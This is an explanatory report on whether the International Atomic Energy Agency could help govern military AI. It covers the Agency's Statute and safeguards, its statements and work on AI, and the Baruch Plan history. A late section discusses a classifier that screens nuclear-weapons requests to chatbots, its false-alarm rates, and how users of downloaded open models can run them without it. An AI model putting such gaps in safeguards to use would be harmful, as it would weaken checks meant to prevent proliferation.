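# Could the International Atomic Energy Agency help govern military AI?

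## The IAEA, military AI and the question of a role

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes peaceful nuclear technology. It also uses safeguards, a system of accounting, monitoring and inspection, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Military AI is artificial intelligence used by armed forces, in areas from logistics and intelligence to targeting, autonomous weapons and nuclear command. No international body inspects military AI, and people who want one often cite the IAEA as the example to follow.

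In 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. Few other organisations inspect the sensitive facilities of so many governments. But all of this work concerns nuclear material, and the Agency's agreements give it far more access in some countries than in others.

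### How the Agency works

The Agency's founding treaty, the *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (reprinted 2016), took effect on 29 July 1957. It set up a General Conference, a Board of Governors and a staff (the Secretariat) under a Director General.

Every member state has a seat and one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. Its 70th session opened in Vienna on 14 September 2026, as Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026) reported. The Conference approves the budget, admits members and can suspend them. It makes recommendations on most other matters.

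The 35-state Board of Governors makes most of the IAEA's important decisions, including whether to approve each safeguards agreement. Under the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight world regions is not represented among those ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that region. The General Conference elects another 22 members, taking regional balance into account. The leading nuclear countries therefore hold seats more or less permanently, but none of them has a veto, because the Board decides by simple majority, or by two-thirds on the budget.

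The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the Conference's approval, and controls the office. Neither the Director General nor the staff may take instructions from any government or disclose industrial secrets they learn on the job. Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, was also a candidate for UN Secretary-General in late 2026, according to Global Dispatches' *The Race for Secretary General is Narrowing*.

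Advocates of AI inspection most often have in mind the IAEA's procedure for handling breaches. An inspector who finds a breach reports it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that the state has broken its undertakings, it calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the non-compliance to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Agency followed this procedure with Iraq in 1991, according to a US Department of Energy timeline (2021).

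The Board's sanctions are mild. It can cut off the Agency's assistance, ask for the return of materials and recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's membership rights. A state that never wanted the assistance loses little. Stronger measures are up to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. Those five are also the states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons. The Agency verifies whether a state is keeping a commitment by gathering evidence, and mostly leaves enforcement to others.

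### What the Statute covers

The Statute mentions military purposes often, which can give the impression of a general mandate over weapons. The wording is narrower than that.

Article II commits the Agency to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance to "further any military purpose". This limits the Agency's own assistance and gives it no power over armies. It could even hinder some work on military AI. An IAEA programme that helped a defence ministry test its targeting software would be hard to reconcile with Article II, even if the aim was to make the software safer.

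Article III.A.5 of the IAEA's Statute is the legal basis for safeguards. It allows the Agency to apply them to whatever it supplies itself, to "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" if the parties ask, and to any of a state's activities "in the field of atomic energy" if that state asks. The phrase about bilateral and multilateral arrangements does not mention atomic energy, so it could be argued to cover an AI agreement, but the rest of the Statute makes that argument hard to sustain. Article XII describes inspectors who account for fissionable material, and Article XX defines only nuclear materials: plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium on one list, and natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium on another. The Board may add to both lists, but computer chips would be very out of place on either.

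The Statute's broadest language is in Article III.B.1, which requires the Agency to act in conformity with UN policies towards "safeguarded worldwide disarmament" and with agreements that states reach under those policies. But this requirement applies to the Agency "in carrying out its functions", so the natural reading is that it governs how the Agency performs its existing functions and does not add a new one. States could widen the Statute by amendment, which requires a two-thirds vote in the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members.

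Article III.A.6, which has no military content, may matter more for AI. It lets the Agency set safety standards for protecting health and for the "minimization of danger to life and property". These standards also concern nuclear operations. Software that helps run a reactor is plausibly part of such an operation, though software that steers a drone is not.

### The NPT and the three kinds of safeguards agreement

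The Agency's most extensive inspection rights follow from a later treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, according to an IAEA summary of the legal framework. Five members qualify: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. All other members forgo nuclear weapons. Article III.1, reproduced in Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, requires them, but not the five nuclear-weapon states, to accept IAEA safeguards for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that promise.

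Three kinds of agreement follow from this division, as the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* sets out.

| Agreement | States | What it covers | What the Agency checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | Non-nuclear-weapon states | All nuclear material in the state's territory or under its control | That the state does not divert material to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives |
| Voluntary-offer | The five nuclear-weapon states | Material in facilities that the state offers and the Agency selects | That the material stays in peaceful use, or leaves safeguards only as the agreement allows |
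| Item-specific | India, Israel and Pakistan, all outside the NPT | Only the material, facilities and other items that the agreement names | That the state does not use those items for nuclear weapons or any other military purpose |

A state may conclude an additional protocol, which gives the Agency more information and wider access to look for undeclared activities. According to an IAEA overview, if a state with a comprehensive agreement concludes a protocol, it must accept the whole model text, while other states may choose which measures to accept.

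The protocol makes a large difference to what the Agency can conclude. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the Agency's safeguards statement for 2025, counts 190 states under safeguards that year, 182 of them with comprehensive agreements. (Xinhua gives 191, which matches an IAEA document's count of states with agreements in force in mid-2025.) Of the 182, 138 also had an additional protocol. For 75 of these, the Agency concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. For the other 63, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. It reached the same limited conclusion for 32 states without a protocol. It could draw no conclusion for another 11, which have few or no nuclear activities and still use an outdated exemption from some safeguards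 duties. In June 2026 the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, noted that Guinea and Somalia had brought both kinds of agreement into force that year. This takes the number of states with both to 140.

Even with decades of practice and a material that instruments can detect, the Agency gives its full assurance for fewer than half of the states it inspects. It is much easier to confirm what a state has declared than to establish that it has left nothing out, and a ban on some military use of AI would require inspectors to do the harder task from the start.

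The IAEA has the fewest rights in the nuclear-armed states, the countries whose nuclear command systems might one day contain AI. The voluntary offers of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states cover civilian material and sites, as the Arms Control Association notes, though all five have also concluded additional protocols. These arrangements have some practical value. The IAEA's *Legally bound* mentions the large amounts of plutonium under safeguards in the United Kingdom and the convenience of sealing a shipment in the nuclear-weapon state it comes from. They are also something of a precedent, because they show that nuclear powers will admit international inspectors to sites they have offered themselves. But neither voluntary-offer nor item-specific agreements open warhead stores, missile bases or command posts to inspectors, and North Korea is outside inspection altogether.

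### What counts as military AI

There is no multilaterally agreed definition of AI, as Unal and Richard (2024) point out in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a paper for the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. States also disagree about what counts as military. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) observe in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a study from the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, that some armed forces police borders, fight organised crime and deliver medical supplies, while others confine themselves to defence and combat.

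Most military uses of AI involve no weapon. Persi Paoli and colleagues list logistics, training, personnel management and medical support alongside intelligence and command. A program that predicts when a truck engine will fail is military AI if an army runs it, and it is often adapted from a civilian product. This differs from nuclear safeguards, where an inspector looks for material missing from the civilian side, because an army can copy a civilian program without removing anything.

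Three uses bear directly on decisions about force, and most of the argument about international control concerns them.

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. An example is a drone that loses its radio link, keeps searching, recognises a vehicle as an enemy tank and strikes it. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that advanced autonomy is useful to armed forces even where a person makes the final decision to fire. The same aircraft might therefore be an autonomous weapon or not, depending on a software setting, and an inspector could not tell which by looking only at the airframe.

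Decision-support tools leave the choice with people but shape what they see. For example, a program might search surveillance footage, rank possible targets and present the list to an officer for approval. Such tools could reduce harm to civilians. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe systems that combine blast radius, population density and timing to advise whether a strike would be lawful. They also describe how a system that lacks information about local customs could misidentify men who normally carry arms as a threat. Unal and Richard hold that humans remain responsible for complying with international law whatever tool they use. That responsibility does not ensure that an officer with many recommendations to review and little time will examine each one carefully.

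Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, procedures and people that a state relies on to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and order their use. One example of AI in this area is a program that compares satellite and radar signals and warns duty officers of a possible missile launch. This is a form of decision support, but an error could do far more harm here than in other forms. Persi Paoli and colleagues concede that secrecy makes any detailed discussion partly speculative. They report that several nuclear-armed states have declared that they have no plans to integrate AI into nuclear decision-making. Such declarations support human control, the principle that people, not machines, decide on the use of force. However, they do not obviously rule out the warning program, which makes no decisions itself but may determine what the decision-makers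 believe.

This last use is not a natural fit for the IAEA, even though it is nuclear. Safeguards exist to stop states from turning peaceful material into weapons, while command and control concerns the use of weapons that states already have. The Agency no longer monitors the material in those weapons, if it ever did.

### Five roles and two questions

"Governing" military AI could mean several kinds of work, and a body that is good at one may be useless at another. Each case here is judged against five roles, illustrated with examples from the IAEA's nuclear work.

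1. Assess evidence. The body collects information and publishes an account that governments can share. The Agency assembles and circulates what its members report about nuclear science. For military AI, a panel might report how often target-recognition systems fail outside the conditions of their training.
2. Set standards. The body writes down what good practice is, as the Agency does for nuclear safety. An AI counterpart could be a common set of tests that a system must pass before a commander may rely on it.
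3. Verify compliance. The body gathers evidence on whether a state is keeping a specific commitment. Safeguards do this for nuclear material. The hardest AI case would be to confirm that a state has kept a model out of its launch decisions.
4. Host talks and take incident reports. The body gives states a regular place to meet and a channel for bad news. The General Conference and the Board are such meeting places. For AI, a state could use the channel to explain that a drone crossed a border because of a software fault.
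5. Assist states. The body trains people and supplies expertise, as the Agency does for civilian nuclear programmes. For AI, this might mean teaching officials from small defence ministries how to review a new system for legality.

Of the five roles, verification requires the most from governments. It needs a rule precise enough to check, something an inspector can observe, and a state willing to let the inspector in. The other four roles can begin without a treaty, and current proposals inside the UN lean toward that kind of work. The road map for multilateral action by Persi Paoli and colleagues includes a UN-led dialogue, principles that could grow into voluntary norms, confidence-building measures, work with companies and researchers, and capacity-building, but not inspection. Although the phrase "an IAEA for AI" brings inspectors to mind, the work that could most readily begin does not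 need them.

People often confuse whether the IAEA itself could help govern military AI with whether a new body should copy it. The IAEA's ability to act depends on its Statute, the skills of its staff, and whether its members, including the nuclear powers, would agree. Its value as a model depends on whether AI offers anything like the conditions that make safeguards work. The answers can differ, since the Agency could advise on AI in nuclear power plants without becoming a model for anything military, and a new AI inspectorate could borrow the Agency's procedures without involving it. Unal and Richard list the UN's disarmament bodies, a new UN agency and forums outside the UN as options for governing military AI, but not a wider mandate for the IAEA.

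Anyone who wants to copy the Agency must also decide which part of it to copy. A body modelled on the Board would reserve seats for the states most advanced in AI and give none of them a veto. If its inspections followed the model of comprehensive agreements, states would have to declare everything relevant and open it to checks, whereas under voluntary offers each military power would choose which of its data centres inspectors could visit. Either arrangement would be an IAEA for AI, but the major military powers have only ever accepted voluntary offers for their own nuclear sites.

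## What the IAEA has said and done about AI

When Rafael Grossi talks about AI in public, he usually talks about electricity. His staff advise nuclear power plants on using AI safely and work on using it to help inspect nuclear material. Neither Grossi nor the Agency appears to have offered to inspect, regulate or set rules for military AI, and his clearest remarks on governing AI in general were sceptical.

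### AI as a customer for nuclear power

On 31 October 2025 Grossi spoke by video to chief executives at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. According to Lokmat Times' *Nuclear energy can meet surging energy demand from AI* (2025), he said that data centres already used 1.5% of the world's electricity and that this share was growing by more than 10% a year. He added that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were signing contracts for nuclear power, and that AI and nuclear energy could "grow together".

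He made the case at greater length that December at the Agency's first International Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Energy. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, he argued that only nuclear energy could provide low-carbon power around the clock at the scale AI needs. He recommended small modular reactors, which an owner can add one at a time as a data centre grows. He called the partnership "Atoms for Algorithms", a play on "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech by US President Dwight Eisenhower that led to the founding of the IAEA.

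Representatives of 252 organisations registered for the symposium. The organisations included 29 regulatory bodies, 25 nuclear suppliers, 23 nuclear operators, 15 government agencies and ministries, and 13 AI and technology companies. The magazine's breakdown has no category for armed forces or arms manufacturers. A defence ministry may have been among the 15 agencies and ministries, but the symposium was about powering data centres and using AI in the nuclear industry.

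Grossi kept to the same theme in 2026. The account in Global Issues of his speech to the General Conference on 14 September mentions AI only as a reason to build reactors. On 23 October he presented the Agency's annual report to the UN General Assembly. Business Standard's *Nuclear power use could more than triple by 2060, says IAEA chief* (2026) again mentions AI only as a source of demand for power, although Grossi also spoke about Iran, North Korea, the war in Ukraine and reports that other countries were talking about acquiring nuclear weapons. This speech would have been a natural place to raise the use of AI in nuclear forces. He may have done so, since news reports leave out much of a long speech, but it was evidently not his main message.

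Former officials have been more forthcoming. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, said that bringing AI into nuclear decision-making raises some of the most consequential questions about technology, according to Global Issues' *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026). He was speaking for himself, not the Agency.

The IAEA's enthusiasm for data centres is unsurprising, because its Statute requires it to promote nuclear energy. But if governments ever asked it to inspect the same data centres, it would be in the awkward position of checking on companies it had courted as customers for reactors. This is probably not a fatal objection, since the Agency already manages a similar conflict by both promoting and inspecting nuclear technology. A new body with no role in promoting reactors would avoid the problem.

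### The RIA Novosti interview

Grossi's fullest comments on AI governance come from an interview with the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, published on 7 July 2026 as *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* ("Grossi opposes global control over artificial intelligence"). He said he was "not a big supporter of what some call AI governance". He said the "algorithmic universe" was so complex that it was almost impossible to take in what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how anyone could put all of that in one bag and pretend to be managing it.

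He preferred a practical approach with some common criteria. He also wanted to work with leading AI companies to obtain "certain minimum guarantees", the way the Agency works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. He said he was optimistic about AI on the whole.

RIA Novosti seems to be the only source for these remarks, and the English here is a translation of a Russian text that may itself be a translation. According to the headline, Grossi opposes "global control" over AI, but in the quoted passage he only doubts that anyone can manage the whole field at once. Someone could hold that view and still want an agreement on one dangerous use of AI. The common criteria he asked for would themselves be a modest form of governance.

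His complexity argument works well against a single regulator for all AI but is much weaker against a narrow rule. The IAEA checks particular commitments about particular material, not everything that happens in the nuclear industries of Russia, China and the United States. It could not have started if it had first needed to understand every reactor, laboratory and weapon. A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches would concern a small number of systems in each country. Checking it would be very hard, but mainly because those systems are secret, and the number of algorithms in the rest of the economy would matter little.

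The comparison with Rosatom also has limits. Nuclear companies admit inspectors because their governments have signed safeguards agreements. No such agreements cover AI companies, so any guarantees would be voluntary unless a government made them binding. An AI company may also know little about how an army uses its model, or be under orders not to discuss it. Cooperation with a company may also exclude its military work. Rosatom builds civilian power stations, but it also runs Russia's nuclear-weapons complex, which IAEA inspectors do not enter.

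On 8 July, RIA Novosti published another part of the interview under a headline in which Grossi calls for final decisions to stay with people as AI develops. The exchange itself was narrower. The interviewer asked whether he would use AI as "secretary-general of the IAEA", a post that does not exist, and probably meant the UN job. Grossi replied, "Of course. But the final decision must remain with a human." This is compatible with the principle of human control over the use of force, but he was answering a question about how he would run an office, so it would be a stretch to cite it as an IAEA position on weapons.

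### A candidate's views

Grossi was running for UN Secretary-General when he gave the interview, and RIA Novosti reported in a third extract that he promised to talk to everyone if elected. Russia, China and the United States, the countries he named when discussing AI, can each veto that appointment. A candidate who proposed to supervise their AI would have risked a lot for little gain. Grossi's doubts may well be his real opinion, but his candidacy is a reason not to treat them as the Agency's considered policy.

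The race was still undecided in early December 2026, with the new term due to begin on 1 January. A candidate needs at least nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto. In the tenth straw poll, on 30 November, Grossi received seven votes to encourage him and eight to discourage him, including three from permanent members, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. He had placed second in an earlier poll, with nine in favour and four against, according to Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth poll with 11 in favour, though two permanent members also opposed her. Grossi's chances looked poor, but the Council had not ruled anyone out.

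The reasons for the opposition may matter more for military AI than the result. Al Jazeera cites a South China Morning Post report that Beijing had rejected Grossi for being too close to Washington, and Iran accuses the IAEA of bias towards the United States and Europe. These complaints are partly about Grossi himself, so a new Director General might face fewer of them. But China would have to trust the Agency a great deal before giving it any access to its military software, and the reported objection suggests that China currently lacks that trust.

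### How the safeguards department uses AI

The Agency's most detailed published thinking on AI is about its own inspections. From 27 to 29 January 2025, its Department of Safeguards held a workshop in Vienna with 30 outside experts from universities, research institutions, governments and companies. The IAEA's summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (STR-406), presents the participants' views rather than Agency policy, although two directors in the department wrote in the introduction that the findings would inform its internal rules on AI.

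Inspectors already use AI to review surveillance footage and to find relevant items in open sources such as news reports. Cameras in a nuclear plant record many hours in which nothing happens. A program can search the footage for movement near stored material and mark the passages a person should watch. The participants suggested testing newer models, which handle both images and text, for spotting unexpected movements, and using AI to predict when surveillance equipment will fail.

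The participants were more concerned about large language models, which generate text. They described "hallucinations", plausible answers that are completely wrong, as inevitable in these models at the time. One partial remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents, gives the relevant passages to the model, and asks it to answer from them with references. An analyst can then check the references. The answer may still be wrong, since the search may miss the right document or the model may misread it. For many tasks the participants preferred smaller, more transparent programs, which can be more reliable for a well-defined job and need less computing power.

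They concluded that AI could not replace the Agency's analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. This caution makes sense, because a government accused of cheating will want to know who reached the finding and on what evidence. Grossi said at the December symposium that AI still needed a human "to understand the politics behind a safeguards footnote", as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

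If a program fails to mark the 20 seconds in which someone moves a container, the inspector may never watch them and so unknowingly base a conclusion on incomplete evidence. Military decision-support tools divide the work between program and person in the same way and have the same weakness. Keeping a person at the end of the process helps only if somebody also measures what the program leaves out. The workshop recommended such checks, including quality controls on AI outputs throughout a system's life and internal satellite-imagery benchmarks made under inspectors' real working conditions.

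The Agency could publish what it learns from those checks. Armed forces rarely release error rates for their own decision-support tools, so data from another organisation that uses AI to sift surveillance material would be valuable, even if it came from monitoring uranium. But testing its own tools would not qualify the IAEA to inspect military ones. Its staff can open their own programs, examine the training data and rerun tests, and no defence ministry has offered them similar access to its tools.

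The workshop also gives some idea of how much expertise the Agency would need to acquire. It was held largely so that staff could learn from outsiders, and participants listed limited computing infrastructure and resources among the department's constraints. Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom helped pay for the workshop. Participants also warned that rules for AI can go out of date quickly, and a technical summary from January 2025 may already be out of date.

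### AI in nuclear power plants

Outside safeguards, most of the Agency's work on AI concerns civilian reactors. At the symposium, Grossi said operators can use AI to predict when equipment will fail and to detect abnormal readings. He said designers can use it to model reactors and materials, and safety specialists can use it to simulate accidents and prepare emergency procedures.

Plants need guidance on this because the consequences of a program's mistakes depend partly on how the plant uses it. Suppose a program learns how a pump normally vibrates and warns the operators when the vibrations change. A false warning wastes some time on an unnecessary inspection. Missing a real fault matters little if engineers still inspect the pump on a fixed schedule, but it could be serious if managers have cancelled those inspections because the program seemed reliable. A good standard therefore has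 to cover the working routine around the program as well as its accuracy.

The IAEA has an AI working group within ISOP, its network on innovation for operating nuclear plants. *Цифровая трансформация атомной отрасли* (2026), published by the Russian technology outlet CNews, reports on a side event during the General Conference in September 2026. Nelly Ngoy Kubelwa of the Agency said there that the group was studying the possibilities, limits and risks of AI in nuclear power and planned to issue recommendations on safe and responsible use. Rosatom's head of digital strategy, Diana Syunyaeva, called for common international methods and principles for using and regulating AI, and offered Rosatom's help in developing them. An engineer from China Nuclear Power Engineering described how his company uses AI from design through to operation. The account reads like a press release and records no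 disagreements.

So the Agency can bring Russian and Chinese specialists into a discussion of common AI standards, at least when the subject is civilian reactors. Such standards are close to the "common criteria" that Grossi favoured in July, but the discussion is a little at odds with his doubts about covering several countries at once. The difference is presumably that civilian reactors are a smaller subject. Nuclear operators also share an interest in preventing accidents, since a serious one anywhere damages the whole industry, and they have long experience of regulators who ask for test results.

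The computer security part of this work is more obviously relevant to the military, because an attacker could tamper with an AI system to disrupt a plant. The Agency already publishes guidance on computer security for nuclear facilities. Participants in the IAEA workshop recommended treating AI risks within such broader security frameworks, and they singled out AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of actions by themselves. Without strong restrictions, an agent could give an intruder access, alter data or do something its owner did not intend. A defence ministry has the same worries about its own agents, and it could use the civilian advice without accepting inspections.

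Such advice would be of limited use for military AI. Operators of a nuclear plant can usually respond to a doubtful reading by shutting the reactor down, because a stopped reactor with working cooling is fairly safe. A commander who doubts a missile warning has no such safe option, because ignoring a real attack and responding to a false one could both be disastrous. Guidance written for reactors can show how to test a system and record its failures, but it cannot settle what an officer should do when the system may be wrong.

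### Could AI help someone build a nuclear weapon?

The AI question closest to the Agency's mandate is whether AI could make it easier to acquire a nuclear weapon. The IAEA workshop discussed this only briefly. Participants noted that AI may be used in producing nuclear material, including in enrichment, which raises the proportion of uranium-235 in uranium, and reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. Both processes have civilian purposes but can also supply material for weapons. The participants said policymakers and industry would need to work together to prevent misuse. The department's directors added that AI might change the "proliferation landscape" in ways that undermine safeguards. The published summary gives no estimate of the size of this effect.

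Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or enriched uranium, even with an excellent design. Getting this material has long been the main obstacle, and the Agency keeps count of it. That is a fairly good reason not to panic about AI spreading design knowledge, which would make safeguards on material more important but wouldn't change how they work. AI help with enrichment or reprocessing would be more troubling because it would make the material easier to produce. It might also help a state hide a plant by making it smaller or more efficient.

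AI could also help a state deceive inspectors. The participants warned that generative AI allows disinformation on an unprecedented scale, including false images, video, audio and text. The Agency relies partly on open sources to look for undeclared activities, so forgeries could distract it from a real site or incriminate an innocent state. Authenticating such evidence clearly falls within the safeguards department's existing work.

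AI companies have also begun to address the risk. In 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, announced a classifier for conversations on nuclear subjects. The classifier is a program meant to separate worrying requests from harmless ones, such as a student's question about how a reactor works.

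Dangerous conversations are difficult to sort from harmless ones because the two share most of their vocabulary and because dangerous ones are presumably very rare. Suppose users hold a million conversations about nuclear topics, and ten are dangerous. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless conversations will produce nine correct alarms and about a thousand false ones. Someone will have to review all of these alarms, more than 99% of which will be false.

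Small tests are a poor way to measure errors this rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a hundred would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on a test of 300 harmless prompts (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). A perfect score is therefore compatible with thousands of false alarms per million conversations. Prompts written for a test may also be easier to classify than what real users type, especially users trying to hide their purpose.

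A Chinese AI company is unlikely to send its model for testing to the National Nuclear Security Administration, an American weapons agency, and many governments would be reluctant to rely on a standard written by one nuclear-armed state. The IAEA could instead convene specialists from several countries to agree on categories of request that every developer should test for, and on the minimum information that a developer should publish about its results. This would be close to the common criteria and minimum guarantees that Grossi described to RIA Novosti.

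Secrecy would restrict what the Agency could do. A convincing test of an AI model's weapons knowledge needs people who know which details are dangerous, and a full list of those details would help a bomb-maker. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the nuclear-weapon states from helping others make nuclear weapons, so they could not give such a list to an international staff drawn largely from countries without such weapons. The Agency could sensibly concentrate on enrichment, reprocessing and the concealment of material, which its staff know well, while the nuclear-weapon states test for knowledge of weapon design themselves and report only the result.

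Such tests would also not cover every model. Some developers release their models for anyone to download, and a user who runs a private copy can leave out the classifier. Tests of what the model itself knows would be more useful in those cases, provided the developer runs them before release.

### Which roles this work supports

The case for an IAEA role is strongest in setting standards and assisting states, but only for AI in civilian nuclear facilities. The Agency has a working group, a mandate for nuclear safety and a large audience. Grossi told the symposium that more than 30 newcomer countries were looking to introduce nuclear energy, and that many were also exploring AI. The Agency could also assess evidence on AI and proliferation, ideally in regular reports much more detailed than the few lines in the workshop summary.

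The IAEA has shown that it can bring together nuclear operators, regulators and technology companies for talks, including specialists from rival powers. Talks on military AI would involve different people, whom the Agency has no obvious authority to invite. Its members could ask it to hold a technical meeting on a subject relevant to both groups, such as protecting AI systems in nuclear facilities from sabotage. Such a meeting would be an inexpensive experiment and would not require inspectors.

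The Agency has no comparable basis for verifying military AI. It has useful experience using AI to verify what states do with nuclear material, but no state has given it the right to examine a military model. Its Director General has also said he doubts that anyone could govern the field as a whole. Any proposal for IAEA inspectors in this area would have to come from member states, including the major military powers.

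## From the Baruch Plan to proposals for an IAEA for AI

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would own the world's fissionable material and run the most dangerous nuclear plants itself. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the IAEA, which opened in 1957, had far weaker powers. People who ask for an "IAEA for AI" usually have this weaker body in mind, but some of their proposals would need powers closer to those in the Baruch Plan.

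### The Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful and rid national arsenals of atomic weapons. Only the United States had such weapons, so the American plan mattered most. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote that plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal.

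According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history written with AI in mind, the consultants assumed that inspection would not be enough. A government that owned a plant able to make bomb material could comply for years, then expel the inspectors and start building bombs. The consultants therefore wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to do all the dangerous work. It would mine and refine the uranium, run its own reactors and research even the military uses of atomic energy. Countries could still have civilian power stations, which the Authority would license, inspect and supply with fuel.

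The Authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so if the system collapsed, each major power would have some on its own territory and none would have a decisive head start. The United States would hand over its assets in stages, which Goldschmidt's *A forerunner of the NPT?* lists as know-how, nuclear installations, fissile material, and finally weapons laboratories and finished bombs. He was scientific adviser to the French delegation at the time and later chaired the IAEA's Board.

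Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen partly to please Congress, presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. He told the Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Baruch had changed the consultants' plan to give much of the mining and refining back to private industry and to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium resources. He also wanted violators punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, with no veto for the permanent members of the Security Council.

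Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons, under which the United States would destroy its bombs within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and there would be no international inspection. On 30 December the Commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The Commission had held more than 200 meetings by May 1948, when it reported that it was deadlocked.

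### Why the Soviet Union refused

The order of the stages was a large part of the problem. Under Baruch's version, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium resources at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until the end and could withdraw before then. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, pointed this out to Truman that summer. He compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

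The Soviet Union also saw inspection itself as dangerous, because it relied on secrecy about the location of its factories and bases for protection against atomic attack. An inspector's map could have been used to choose targets. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude more generally that a monitoring scheme open enough to reassure one side may expose too much of the other, and they find it hard to imagine one that would have satisfied both governments in 1946. Military AI raises the same difficulty, since an inspector who examines a targeting system closely enough to confirm what it does may also learn how to fool it.

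The dispute over the veto got more attention than it deserved. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all argued that abolishing the veto would achieve little. If a great power broke the treaty, the other members would be free to respond as they chose, including by war, and no voting rule would make that decision easier. The same would be true if a great power broke an agreement on military AI. The veto does matter when the offender is a smaller country with an ally among the Security Council's permanent members.

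A fairer plan would probably have failed too. Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. At a foreign ministers' meeting that December, the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved a call for international inspection in November 1946. A few weeks earlier, a Soviet scientific adviser had warned that the delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

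American support was also shallow. Many officials wanted the bomb to offset the large Soviet army in Europe, and many expected the American monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industrial skill and high-grade uranium to catch up soon. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American planners.

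Goldschmidt sees more promise in a second Soviet proposal, which Gromyko made in June 1947. Countries would have kept their own nuclear plants, and an International Control Commission would have inspected them periodically. Its inspectors could have weighed and measured material, checked the accounts and carried out special investigations if they suspected a violation. Goldschmidt considers the proposal very similar to the later NPT and thinks a universal treaty along these lines might have considerably slowed or even prevented the arms race.

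Part of Goldschmidt's argument is about timing. The United States had only about two dozen bombs in mid-1948, too few for it to hide a significant number. By the time he wrote in the 1980s, the superpowers had tens of thousands, and no inspector could have confirmed that either had declared them all. This is a good reason to negotiate limits on a military technology before it is widespread, but it does not show that the 1947 offer was a real opportunity. The evidence about Stalin's intentions suggests it probably wasn't.

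### Atoms for Peace and the NPT bargain

By 1953 the American nuclear monopoly was gone, and President Dwight Eisenhower tried something much smaller. In *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that governments give some of their uranium and fissionable material to an international agency, which would store it safely and share it out for agriculture, medicine and electricity. The first contributions would be small. He thought a great virtue of the idea was that it could begin without "the irritations and mutual suspicions" of setting up worldwide inspection.

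Eisenhower offered benefits first and postponed most of the control, reversing the order Baruch had proposed in 1946. The IAEA's Statute kept Eisenhower's emphasis on peaceful uses and included only limited safeguards. The Agency never became the large bank of nuclear fuel that he described, and it is now best known for inspection, which he had put off.

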